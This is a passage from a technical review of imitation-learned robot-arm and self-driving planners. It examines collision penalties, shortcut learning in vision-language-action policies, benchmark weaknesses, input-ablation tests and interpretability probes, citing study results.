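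The hinge penalty distinguishes these cases. Without it, imitation alone produced a planner that avoided obstacles in almost 98% of the 1,800 test problems. Adding the penalty cut the collision rate from 2.11% to 0.89%, or from about 38 collisions to about 16. The penalty does not encourage clearance, since a fingertip a tenth of a millimetre above the shelf incurs no penalty.

The choice of expert affected collisions more than the penalty did. Fishman and colleagues trained the same network, with the same loss, on 6.54 million paths from a different planner, which often produces dissimilar paths for similar problems. On problems that both planners could solve, this network collided with the scene in 13.78% of cases, compared with 0.94% for the original. The team attributes the difference to the inconsistent demonstrations. The network may have been averaging different solutions, as in the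 pond example, but the experiment did not test for that.

The network also learned to reach the target more strongly than it learned to avoid collisions. The team placed the target inside a table or another object in 800 problems, and the arm collided in 64.25% of them. Every training problem had a reachable target, so no demonstration showed the arm stopping short of the target.

*SAMP* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses a collision penalty that begins when a sampled point on or near the arm comes within 9 cm of an obstacle, so it also discourages near misses. The rest of the loss penalizes differences from the expert's surface points and joint angles. In scenes not used for training, the arm collided in 7% of runs, compared with 16% for Motion Policy Networks, though the two systems also differ in how they represent the arm and its surroundings.

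When Chen and colleagues removed the collision penalty, the success rate was lower throughout training. They show this only as a curve and don't give collision rates. They mention that a different change to the network lowered the rate of reaching the goal, but they don't say this about removing the penalty, which suggests that the extra failures were collisions.

### Copying a path that runs close to an obstacle

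In *MoMa-NMP*, Kan, Liu and colleagues (2026) plan motions for an arm on a wheeled base that has to cross a room and reach into drawers, cabinets and shelves. Their network predicts the next five moves of the base and arm together. They first trained it by behaviour cloning on about 6.7 million simulated paths, with a loss that measures only the gap between predicted and demonstrated moves.

Two programs produced the demonstrations. The planner cuRobo found a route through the room, but it often failed unless the team reduced its safety buffer to 4 mm and relaxed its speed limits. A reactive controller, Geometric Fabrics, then adjusted the moves along the route to keep the robot further from obstacles. The team also trained a version on cuRobo's unadjusted moves and compared the two versions on 9,937 simulated problems.

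| Training | Success | Collision before reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning cuRobo's moves | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Cloning the adjusted moves | 64.8% | 34.1% |
| Cloning the adjusted moves, then on-policy refinement | 87.0% | 12.3% |

The policy cloned from cuRobo's moves reached the goal region in 99.7% of scenes if collisions are ignored, but it hit something in more than half of them. As in the earlier ditch example, the demonstrated path probably left too little clearance for the policy's own errors. Adjusting the demonstrated moves while keeping the same routes, network and loss cut collisions by about a third. Clearance may not explain all of that reduction, because the adjusted moves were also slower and more realistic.

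The last row of the table adds on-policy refinement, which trains the policy on situations it reaches by its own actions. It works as follows:

1. The robot moves through simulated rooms. A teacher controls it at first, and control passes gradually to the policy in training.
2. In each situation, a frozen copy of the cloned policy proposes five moves.
3. Geometric Fabrics, which has the exact position of every obstacle, corrects the proposed moves.
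4. The policy in training learns to output the corrected moves from the partial view that its sensors provide.

During refinement, the policy still learns to match given moves, so the large improvement did not require giving up imitation. Refinement changed the situations the policy was trained on and supplied moves that accounted for the obstacles there. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes. Geometric Fabrics alone solved only 17.2% of the problems, because it gets stuck when the path to the goal first leads away from the goal. It solved 92.5% when the cloned policy proposed moves.

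The refined policy succeeded in 62 of 80 trials on a real robot in rooms not used in training. All 18 failures were collisions. Some were with chairs, which the training scenes did not include, or with obstacles almost hidden from the sensors. In separate trials, Kan and colleagues tested a version trained on complete obstacle shapes instead of realistic partial views. It succeeded in 24 of 44 trials, compared with 35 of 44 for the policy trained on partial views, and often hit the hidden part of a partly visible obstacle. Those collisions came from a mismatch between the sensor data in training and in use, which a better loss function would not have fixed.

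None of the arm studies discussed here measures how prediction error on recorded movements relates to task success on a real arm. Codevilla and colleagues measured the equivalent relation for simulated cars. The policy that nearly always reached the goal region but collided in 53% of scenes suggests that the relation could be weak for arms, but reaching a goal is a different measure from prediction error.

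### A high success rate without sight of the obstacles

One result seems to show that a planner can do well without collision information in its loss. *Keypoint-based Diffusion for Robotic Motion Planning on the NICOL Robot* (Clasmeier, Habekost and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model trained to plan for one arm of a humanoid robot seated at a table. The model learned from 100,000 expert paths with an ordinary imitation loss and solved 90.5% of its test problems.

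The main difference is what counts as solving a problem. The model generates a batch of plans, a separate program checks each one for collisions, and the problem counts as solved if at least one plan reaches the target without touching anything. Fishman et al. and Kan et al. give their policies a single attempt. If each plan had only a 20% chance of being collision-free, and the plans were independent, a batch of ten would contain at least one collision-free plan 89% of the time. The score therefore reflects the checking program as much as the model, although generating several plans and discarding the bad ones is a sensible way to run a robot.

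Clasmeier and colleagues also trained the model without the obstacles in its input, as a blind baseline. They repeated the comparison using only the longer expert paths for training, because many of the shorter ones went almost straight to the target.

| Training paths | Obstacles in the input | All test problems | Problems with longer paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | yes | 90.50% | 75.34% |
| All | no | 88.00% | 69.17% |
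| Longer only | yes | 91.17% | 77.40% |
| Longer only | no | 92.00% | 78.67% |

The best planner in the table received no information about the obstacles. Each scene held only three or four boxes, spaced at least 30 cm apart, so a varied batch of plausible movements would often include one that missed them all. The obstacle input did make the plans slightly shorter, so the network made some use of it.

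The missing collision term is probably not the main reason that the obstacle input helped so little. Kan and colleagues' cloned policy also lacked one, yet it solved nearly two-thirds of much harder problems with a single attempt at each, which it could hardly have done without using the obstacle data. Clasmeier and colleagues suspect biases in their dataset, including a fixed hand orientation that limits the variety of movements. They also point out that their point cloud shows the obstacles but not the arm. When Fishman and colleagues left the arm's surface out of their point cloud, their success rate fell from 95.33% to 65.06%. A collision term would at least have penalised plans that went through boxes, but Clasmeier's team knew of no suitable collision checker that could run during training.

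### Instructions and memorised movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs the arm's next movements. Training makes those movements match recorded ones. The loss varies between models, but none of the losses discussed here includes a term for whether the arm picked up the right object.

Researchers have compared many VLA policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. The policy controls the arm, and the benchmark checks whether it completed the task rather than scoring path similarity. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the scores are still misleading, because the test tasks have the same objects, instructions and goals as the training tasks, and their starting positions differ too little for a person to notice.

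Zhou and colleagues therefore changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and retested three well-known policies, OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, with 50 attempts per task. The table shows the average success rate on one group of ten tasks.

| Change to the task | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Different colour, texture or size of objects | 96% | 94% | 97% |
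| Reworded instruction | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Different background | 98% | 39% | 46% |
| Objects moved | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Different object or action requested | 0% | 0% | about 0% |

Moving the objects caused a similar collapse in the other three groups of tasks, where $\pi_{0.5}$ had average success rates between 8% and 20% and the other two policies were at or near zero. The 38% in the table averages four tasks on which $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in at least 88% of attempts and six on which it never succeeded. In another test, which moved objects progressively farther, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed completely at shifts above 0.2 simulator units, and $\pi_{0.5}$ at shifts above 0.4.

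The requests in the last row used only objects and actions that had appeared in training, but the policies almost never carried them out.

Zhou and colleagues also show what the arm does when it fails. In one task, the arm is instructed to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm made the same movement and reached for the soup. When they moved the target or took it away, the arm followed almost the same path and reached for where the object had been. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still put the dressing in the basket. All of these movements would score very high on similarity to the demonstration. However, these are examples from single tasks, and the study does not report how often each failure occurs.

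Zhou and colleagues conclude from such cases that the policies disregard the instruction and replay movements from training. The claim that they disregard the instruction is too strong. The ten tasks in the table all start with the same objects in the same places, and include opening a drawer, turning on the stove and putting the bowl on a plate. A policy that ignored the instruction could not complete these tasks 98% of the time, or keep doing so after the instructions were reworded. The policy must use the words at least to choose among memorised movements. The nonsense instruction probably did no harm because, in the group that contains the salad dressing task, the objects on the table differ from task to task, so the image alone can show which movement is wanted.

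Narrow training data explains most of the failure with moved objects. If an object always stands in nearly the same spot, a memorised movement fits the recordings as well as one guided by the camera, so minimising the loss does not favour either. The benchmark hid the memorising, though it did not cause it, because it tested the policies in almost the same scenes as the recordings.

### When the camera angle gives away the task

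Three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from many sources, failed in a similar way, even though the pool contains many objects and places. When told to put a spoon on a towel, they moved to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the pool. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace such errors to how the pool is put together.

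Each contributing dataset has its own tasks, and usually its own camera position and background. Once they are pooled, the background can reveal which dataset a recording comes from, and therefore which tasks are likely. Xing and colleagues measure this link with normalised mutual information. Let $u$ be what matters for the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and let $v$ be what does not, such as the camera angle. $H$ is the variety of each in bits, and $I(u,v)$ is how many bits one reveals about the other. For two datasets of equal size that share no values of $u$ or $v$,

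$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of $u$ and $v$ within each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one camera angle, $C$ is 0 and the link has its maximum value of 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to one third.

More variety within each dataset weakens the link between camera angle and task but doesn't remove it, because the angle still identifies the dataset with certainty. Overlap between datasets can remove the link, because the angle gives no information about the task if both datasets use the same angles in the same proportions. Xing and colleagues examined a selection of 182,158 tasks from Open X-Embodiment and found only 165 shared between datasets.

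One experiment tested this explanation with pairs of small datasets made in LIBERO. Each dataset combined its own range of camera angles with its own set of object positions. For the test, the camera angles were swapped between the two sets of positions. When the two ranges of angles were narrow and far apart in training, the policies performed the task that had gone with the camera angle and never succeeded. Widening each range or bringing the two closer together reduced this behaviour and led to some successes. More object positions also helped the two policies that take instructions, but not a third that relies on images alone.

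Adding variety hurt performance when the variety was tied to the task. In one experiment, the team increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving each task its own angle. The policy's success on swapped combinations of task and angle fell to zero because each angle now identified a single task.

The effect also appeared on a real arm. Xing and colleagues trained $\pi_0$ further on recordings in which each of two camera positions always came with its own instruction. With the pairings swapped, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 20% of trials.

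| Training data | Shortcut score (0 is best) | Success on swapped combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Each instruction recorded from one camera position | 0.6 | 20% |
| Added recordings of a third object from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| Added artificial views from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

A person assigned the shortcut score by judging how strongly the arm tended to perform the wrong task. The third object added new recordings as well as overlap, so some of its benefit might come from the extra training data. That objection doesn't apply to the artificial views, because they showed the same arm movements from another angle.

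In these experiments, changing the data removed most or all of the shortcut while the training loss stayed the same. That makes the data the main cause, but it does not rule out the loss as a contributing cause, because the team did not try any other. In the original recordings, following the camera position and following the instruction predict the same movements, so both rules score equally well on an action-matching loss. A different training method might still have favoured following the instruction.

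### Finding the right object and grasping it

A single success rate cannot show whether an arm reached for the wrong object or failed to grasp the right one. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) distinguishes these failures in a simulated task with five objects on a table and instructions of the form "grasp the mug". Success means holding the named object at the end. A second measure counts attempts in which the arm grasped any object at any time, and a third counts those in which the hand ended within 5 cm of the named object.

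They trained policies on four versions of the task. In the first three, each object had its own region of the table, which grew from 4 × 6 cm, similar to LIBERO, to 12 × 16 cm. In the fourth, objects could stand anywhere in an area of 35 × 50 cm. These are the results for SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, over 100 attempts each:

| Placement of objects | Success | Grasped anything | Ended near the named object |
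|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can still grasp but can no longer pick out the named object. The middle rows of the table do not fit this conclusion well. With the largest regions, the hand always ended near the named object but grasped something in only half the attempts, so most of the failures were failures to grasp. The policy was also doing more than going to a remembered spot. If objects were spread evenly over their regions, a hand that always went to the centre of the region would have been within 5 cm of the object in at most about half the attempts.

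A test with unfamiliar combinations of object and region gives stronger evidence of a shortcut. The team used the small regions again, training the policy with each object in three of the five regions and testing it with that object in the other two. The policy had therefore practised with every object and in every region.

| Object and region | Success | Grasped anything | Ended near the named object |
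|---|---|---|---|
| Combination seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| New combination | 0% | 31% | 2% |

With familiar combinations, the hand always ended near the named object, although that object could be in any of three places, so the policy must have used the camera image to tell which. With new combinations, it grasped something in 31 attempts but never finished with the right object. Picking at random among the five objects would have produced about six correct grasps. The policy most likely went to a place where the named object had stood in training and took whatever was there. If so, it was following the instruction, but it had learned the object's name partly as a set of places. The obvious cause is the correlation in the training data, as in the experiments of Xing and colleagues.

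Narrow data cannot explain the failure when objects were placed anywhere in the area, because those demonstrations covered all of it. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 changed SmolVLA's success rate from 2% to 1%, and that of $\pi_{0.5}$, a model about eight times as large, from 4% to 6%. Emukpere and colleagues take this as evidence that more data alone does not solve the problem.

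The short training run weakens that conclusion. The default schedule has 30,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 3.84 million examples. The larger dataset has 100,000 demonstrations of 2.5 seconds each, with 20 recorded moments per second, or 5 million moments in total. On that schedule, the policy would not have gone through the larger dataset even once, and a longer run might have made better use of it.

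Choosing the object is also only part of the difficulty in this version. Even with a single object on the table, SmolVLA grasped it in only 24% of attempts and was still holding it at the end in 15%. With two objects, success fell to 2% and the rate of grasping anything fell to 4%. Random choice alone would have halved success and left the grasp rate near 24%, so the second object disrupted the grasping itself. The study does not establish why.

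## How can a test show which inputs determine the planned path?

AD-MLP's low path error on nuScenes could not show whether planners that have cameras use them. To find out, researchers change one input, keep the others fixed and measure how the plan moves, as the LIBERO-PRO team did when it replaced an arm's instruction with "xxx". If $f$ is the planner, $x_i$ the input under test and $x_{\text{rest}}$ everything else, the effect of swapping $x_i$ for $x_i'$ is

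$$\Delta_i=\lVert f(x_i',x_{\text{rest}})-f(x_i,x_{\text{rest}})\rVert$$

A large $\Delta_i$ means that the plan depends on the input in that situation. A small $\Delta_i$ could mean that the planner does not use the input, that another input carries the same information, or that the change, such as a new color for a parked car, does not call for a different plan.

Some researchers instead train a second planner on the altered input and compare the two planners' scores. The second planner can learn to compensate for the missing information, so this comparison measures how much information a planner needs to reach a given score. It does not show which inputs the original planner uses.

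### Replacing current images with old ones

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, gave a planner images of the right street from the wrong day. They started from DrivoR, an existing planner that proposes 64 paths from the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command, rates them against the camera images and picks the best. Their version works as follows:

1. DrivoR's image encoder processes the training drives, and a memory bank stores its output for each moment together with the car's position and heading.
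2. During a test, the planner receives no current images. It retrieves up to ten memories recorded within 20 m of the car, each from a different drive.
3. A small network compresses each memory and adds where it was recorded relative to the car.
4. The planner trains for five more rounds on these memories, so that it can learn to use them.

The memories show lanes and crossings, and perhaps how busy a place tends to be. Most come from drives weeks earlier or later, so they cannot show the traffic around the car or the colour of the lights.

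NAVSIMv1 scores a four-second plan for safety and progress. The planner with memories scored 91.1 out of 100. DrivoR scored 93.7 with its cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories, and a simple network given only ego status scored 66.4. The memories therefore recovered 18.2 of the 20.8 points that the cameras added. The last column of the table below gives this share.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither | Share recovered |
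|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 | 88% |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 | 91% |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 | 52% |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 | none |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 | 47% |

Slow driving explains part of the high NAVSIM scores. In four seconds, a car covers 40 m at 10 m/s and 32 m at 8 m/s. If another car has stopped 36 m ahead, the slower plan ends before reaching it, even though the planner had no input showing the stopped car. Löwens and colleagues found that the planner with memories drove more cautiously than DrivoR, especially where traffic is usually dense. It scored nearly as well as DrivoR on avoiding at-fault collisions (98.3 against 99.0) and lost points mainly on progress (86.0 against 90.0).

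The car's recorded motion also reveals some of what the cameras would have shown. When a human driver has already begun braking for a red light, the planner receives the deceleration as part of ego status. A memory of the crossing ahead then suggests where the braking should end. For a four-second plan, continuing the motion the driver began is often enough.

Bench2Drive removes both advantages. It runs 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around a situation such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in. Every route starts from a standstill, so the initial ego status contains no hint, and the car drives in closed loop for much longer than four seconds. The planner with memories completed 21 routes without an infraction, including all five in which another car merges from a slip road, where slowing down before every merge was enough. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, its driving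 score was 28.2, compared with 64.5 for DrivoR. The planner often chose to stay parked, so the team made it pick whichever path it expected to make the most progress, which raised its overall score from 26.6 to 34.7.

When the team added road users to scenes in RealEngine, a simulator that reuses NAVSIM scenes, the planner with memories did worse than the one with neither input. Misleading old images of an empty road may have hurt its performance, but with 21 such tests, the difference could also be chance.

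To check whether DrivoR itself had memorised the test streets and used its cameras only to tell where it was, Löwens and colleagues retrained the camera version without any drives from Pittsburgh and tested it there. It scored 42.7 on NAVSIMv2, against 39.0 for the version trained on all cities, so memorised places do not explain DrivoR's score. Replacing the memories with a detailed road map gave a score of 86.6 on NAVSIMv1, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the road layout.

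The experiment is mainly a test of NAVSIM, where a planner can come within three points of a leading system without any information about the current traffic. It does not show that DrivoR ignores traffic when its cameras work. The planner with memories is a different planner after its extra training, and DrivoR's much better results on Bench2Drive suggest that it does react to other road users. The experiment also reveals little about imitation as a training method, because both planners learned from simulation-based scores for collisions, staying on the road and progress as well as from path similarity.

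### Retraining without images or without motion data

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, ran a similar comparison on planners trained only by imitation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a general image and text model with 7 billion parameters, on about 50,000 moments from nuPlan. The model receives camera images and a text listing the car's current motion, past positions and navigation goal. It writes out its reasoning about the scene, then the planned path as text. The team also trained versions with parts of the input or output missing.

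| Training setup | Average path error over 3 s | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and goal; written reasoning | 0.33 m | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Motion and goal only; no reasoning | 0.32 m | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images, current motion and goal; written reasoning | 0.78 m | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and goal; written reasoning | 2.04 m | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Images only; written reasoning | 2.26 m | 54.56 | 79.19 |

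The blind version matched the full one on every measure, so neither the images nor the written reasoning improved the scores. AD-MLP showed the same result with a far smaller network. Here, the closed-loop score did not reveal that the planner was blind either. The scores cover only three seconds, which probably helped the blind version for the same reason that NAVSIM's four-second window helps blind planners.

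The large errors in the last two rows are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because any planner would place its waypoints badly without knowing the car's speed. A still image doesn't show whether a car is moving at 5 m/s or 15 m/s, a difference of 30 m over three seconds. When all the text was missing, the closed-loop score fell by only 13 points while the open-loop score fell by 38, which fits a planner that misjudges distances more than it misjudges the road.

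The same team also altered the full planner's inputs without retraining it. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.36 when they replaced the images with those of a contradictory scene, and to 92.39 when they instead replaced the driving decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one. Song and colleagues conclude that the plan depends on almost nothing in either input, but their open-loop score is coarse. A plan passes the distance checks if its average and final errors stay within 8 m, and a moment counts as a miss only if some waypoint is more than 6 m out. A plan could therefore shift by several metres without losing a point, so the experiment would have been more informative if the team had reported how far the paths moved.

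### Removing one input at a time

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured that movement directly in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. The model takes video from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

For each of 120 recorded clips, the team generated six plans with the full input and averaged them. They then repeated this with one change at a time: blanking the cameras, removing the ego history, removing only the turning from that history, or swapping the explanation for another. They measured how far the average plan moved along the road, which reflects speed, and across it, which reflects steering.

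Removing the ego history moved the plan along the road about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the explanation had the smallest effect. Removing the ego history and blanking the cameras moved the plan sideways by similar amounts, so the cameras matter far more for steering than for speed. The team repeated the test on 120 clips of unusual events, such as road works and dense pedestrian traffic, and removing the ego history moved the plan along the road about twelve times as far as blanking the cameras did.

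An excellent planner could also have a high ratio. In 6.4 seconds, a car covers 96 m at 15 m/s but only 32 m at 5 m/s, so removing the record must change the plan a great deal unless the planner can work out the speed from successive images. Blanking the cameras has little effect in any clip where the car should continue at the same speed. The ratio therefore shows what determines planned speed in the recorded clips, but not whether the car would brake for something in its way.

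Another result from recorded driving has the same weakness. Across 273 moments with a stationary object 8 to 45 m ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. The objects were mostly cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so a planner that interpreted the scene perfectly would also have driven past them at its usual speed.

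Removing inputs one at a time can also understate an input's role when another input duplicates its information. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) illustrates this redundancy by adding a front camera to planners that already received exact road and traffic data. The camera brought no consistent gain on the paper's own benchmark and improved three of five planners on NAVSIM. Diffusion Planner, for example, lost 0.7 points on the paper's benchmark and gained 0.9 on NAVSIM. Such small changes are unsurprising when the camera mostly repeats data the planner already has.

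### The same scene with and without an obstacle

The best test of whether a car brakes for obstacles is to add one and keep everything else the same. Cercola and colleagues did this in CARLA with pairs of scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of Alpamayo's plans ran into the obstacle's space. At six further sites with a different layout and appearance, 65.0% did.

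At 8 m, the car sometimes has too little room to stop, and most plans at that distance did brake almost to a standstill before entering the obstacle's space. The team therefore tested the model in a second simulator, built from real recordings, where it could replan as it approached. When they placed a stationary car 40 m ahead in 24 scenes, front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, although gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would still have been enough at the relevant moments.

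A further experiment used 38 scenes in which the recording already contained a car ahead in the same lane, so nothing had to be inserted. The team either let that car drive on as recorded or stopped it at a place it had passed through. In 24 scenes, the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with its run behind the moving car, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 of those 24 scenes, while it never hit the moving one.

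A related test rotated a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. The test does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the images changed too, but it shows that the text can be a poor guide to what the car will do.

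Senna, a model that outputs decisions such as "decelerate" instead of a path, has the same problem as Alpamayo. It output a decision to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was a hazard ahead, although changing its speed input did change how often it braked. The experiments show that the models respond too weakly to obstacles, but not that an imitation loss is the cause. The models differ in too many ways to reveal a common cause, and the experiments do not vary how any of them was trained.

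### Shifting the car's motion, heading or goal

Small changes to an input make it possible to ask how strongly the plan responds, and in which direction. Song and colleagues added a sideways component to the velocity that their planner receives as text, equal to a fraction $\delta$ of the car's speed $v$. If the car simply drifted at that sideways speed for the length of the plan, $T$, it would end up $\delta vT$ off its line. The team divided the distance by which the end of the plan moved by this drift:

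$$\text{relative response}=\frac{\lVert p_{\text{end}}-\tilde p_{\text{end}}\rVert}{\delta\,v\,T}$$

A value of 0 means the offset has no effect, and 1 means the plan moves as far as the false velocity alone would carry the car.

| Sideways offset, as a share of speed | 2% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement of the plan's end | 0.55 m | 2.17 m | 3.75 m | 5.89 m | 15.46 m |
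| Relative response | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.04 | 2.17 | 2.04 |

At 9 m/s, an offset of 10% is 0.9 m/s, or 2.7 m of drift over three seconds. The plans moved about twice that far. In recorded driving, a car seldom has a noticeable sideways velocity except in a turn, so the offset may have triggered a turn instead of a drift. Whatever the reason, the response is wrong, because the plan should bring the car back if it is sliding towards the next lane.

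In a second test, the team left the car's current motion unchanged but mirrored its past positions, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides too. In every sample the team inspected by hand, the written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction, but the path went the other way.

GPT-4o, a general model that the team had not trained on driving data, also followed a false velocity. Its relative response to a 10% offset was 1.35, and its plans moved by 2.55 m on average. So a model can extrapolate from the motion in its prompt without being trained on demonstrated paths, although the trained planner did so more strongly.

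Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) could alter inputs more cleanly in *PlanT 2.0* because their planner has no cameras. Its input is a list of boxes representing vehicles, pedestrians, cones and signals, plus a coarse map of the road, so moving a car means editing a few numbers. The planner learned by imitating a rule-based expert in CARLA and drives well, scoring 92.4 on Bench2Drive.

In four scenes, an obstacle blocked the lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to go around. The planner correctly waited. The team then rotated the car in place in small steps. At 10 to 15 degrees, the plan abruptly changed from waiting to driving at normal speed straight into the oncoming traffic.

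Gerstenecker and colleagues trace this to the demonstrations. The expert pulls out only when the road is clear, and every recorded manoeuvre ended well, so in the training data a car at an angle always had a free road ahead. The car's angle therefore predicts the expert's speed as well as the traffic does, much as the camera angle predicted the task for the robot arms. In real driving, an oncoming vehicle could easily appear after a car has begun to pull out.

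Other edits exposed similar rules. When the team moved a set of road works to the opposite lane or to the side of the road, the planned path still swerved as if the works were in front of the car. When they removed the cones and left only the large warning sign, the path went straight through the sign. The planner slowed down for a parked car that was about to pull out, but when the team placed the planner's car less than 6 m from the parked car, the planner chose to drive at 36 km/h, probably because the expert's recordings never included a car pulling out so late.

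These examples come from a few scenes in one simulator, where the obstacles vary little. They are good evidence of what this planner learned and why, but they do not show how often it fails.

Keeping the motion history and changing the goal should also reveal a planner that only extrapolates from past motion. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, ran this test on 3,888 real traffic scenes from Waymo. They added alternative goals, such as turning left where the recorded car went straight, which gave about 9,100 cases. An imitation planner reached the goal in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the enlarged set.

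Most of that drop probably occurred because the planner does not appear to receive the goal as an input. Its inputs are the map and the recent movements of the car and other traffic. The researchers recognised that the comparison was unfair and let the planner follow whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the goal, which raised the figure to 31%. They did not run this version on the original scenes, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difficulty comes from copying and how much from harder goals.

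### When the altered input is unlike anything in training

All of these tests face the same objection. A network that was never trained on black camera images or empty motion records may respond to them arbitrarily, in which case its response reveals little about how it plans on an ordinary street. For example, a planner that fails when its camera images are blacked out may still rely on other inputs when the images are normal.

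The objection applies most strongly to the removal test on Alpamayo, but it also has some force against the velocity probe. A sideways velocity of 30% of forward speed means the car is sliding at an angle of 17 degrees, which hardly ever happens in city traffic. However, the plan already followed an offset of 2% in full, and that corresponds to only about 1 degree. Because the response starts with tiny changes and grows with them, it is hard to dismiss as an artifact of unusual input.

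An altered input is no longer unusual for a planner trained on it. Both Löwens and colleagues and Song and colleagues used such training, but the test then no longer examines the original planner. PlanT 2.0 could be tested with a rotated car without extra training, because its ordinary training already included examples in which the car was slightly shifted and rotated. Its designers report that these examples weakened the shortcut but did not remove it at larger angles.

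A test can also be limited to changes that could really happen. The most convincing case is the car that stops at a place it had really passed through, since every vehicle in the scene belongs there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to make realistic changes to single photographs while keeping the motion history and the route command fixed. When a green light was changed to red, the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. Adding a stop sign made the path shorter.

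Their planner learned its paths from displacement error. Its training loss averages the error of the five best among 50 proposed paths, and it selects the path it predicts will have the lowest error. A planner trained on geometric similarity can therefore evidently learn to respond to a traffic light. However, these two edits are chosen examples, and the paper does not report how often such an edit changed the plan as it should.

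Comparing the altered run with one in which nothing relevant changed also helps. Cercola and colleagues ran their unedited scenes a second time and found no comparable rise in collisions, so random variation in the model's plans cannot explain the effect of the added car. The scenes in each of their CARLA pairs share the same simulated look, so that look alone cannot explain a difference within a pair. But the model was not adapted to CARLA, and it might respond less to a simulated obstacle than to a real one. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that every hazard in the study is synthetic.

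An unnatural input can make a planner look safer than it is. When the same team fed one repeated frame to VaVAM, a planner that uses only video, none of its plans touched the obstacle because they had become too short to reach it.

### Looking inside the planner

Interpretability research examines a network's internal activity for signs of what the network has detected and what it uses. The simplest evidence is attention, the weights a network of this type gives to different parts of its input. As the planner of Song and colleagues wrote out its path, its final layer gave 1.8% of its attention to the images, 27% to the text about motion and goal, and 19% to its own reasoning. Attention is an unreliable measure of influence, because replacing the decision in the reasoning hardly changed the score despite the attention the reasoning received.

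A more detailed method uses sparse autoencoders. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, because the network stores more features than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites the activity $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary $D$. It learns the dictionary and an encoder $E$ by minimising

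$$\lVert x-D\,E(x)\rVert_2^2$$

while allowing only a few entries of $E(x)$ to differ from zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a red light or a left turn.

Gagvani and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on their planner and asked which inputs make the features vary. They combined 9,000 images with three route commands and two motion histories, and split the variation among the inputs:

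| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command alone | 26.1% |
| Motion history alone | 24.0% |
| Command and history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the others | 18.5% |

The image thus contributes to about a third of the variation, which is too much for a planner that only extrapolates from past motion. The exact shares are less informative, because they depend on how much the two motion histories differed. Pairing a standing start with fast driving would have made history look more important than pairing two similar speeds. The shares also describe activity inside the network, some of which may not affect the path.

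The team chose features that had responded strongly to an added stop sign, an added pedestrian or a light turned red. They then increased individual features by hand and measured the change in planned braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of interventions, compared with about half by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the scene change and its effect on braking was only 0.17. Many features that respond to a red light therefore have little effect on braking for it.

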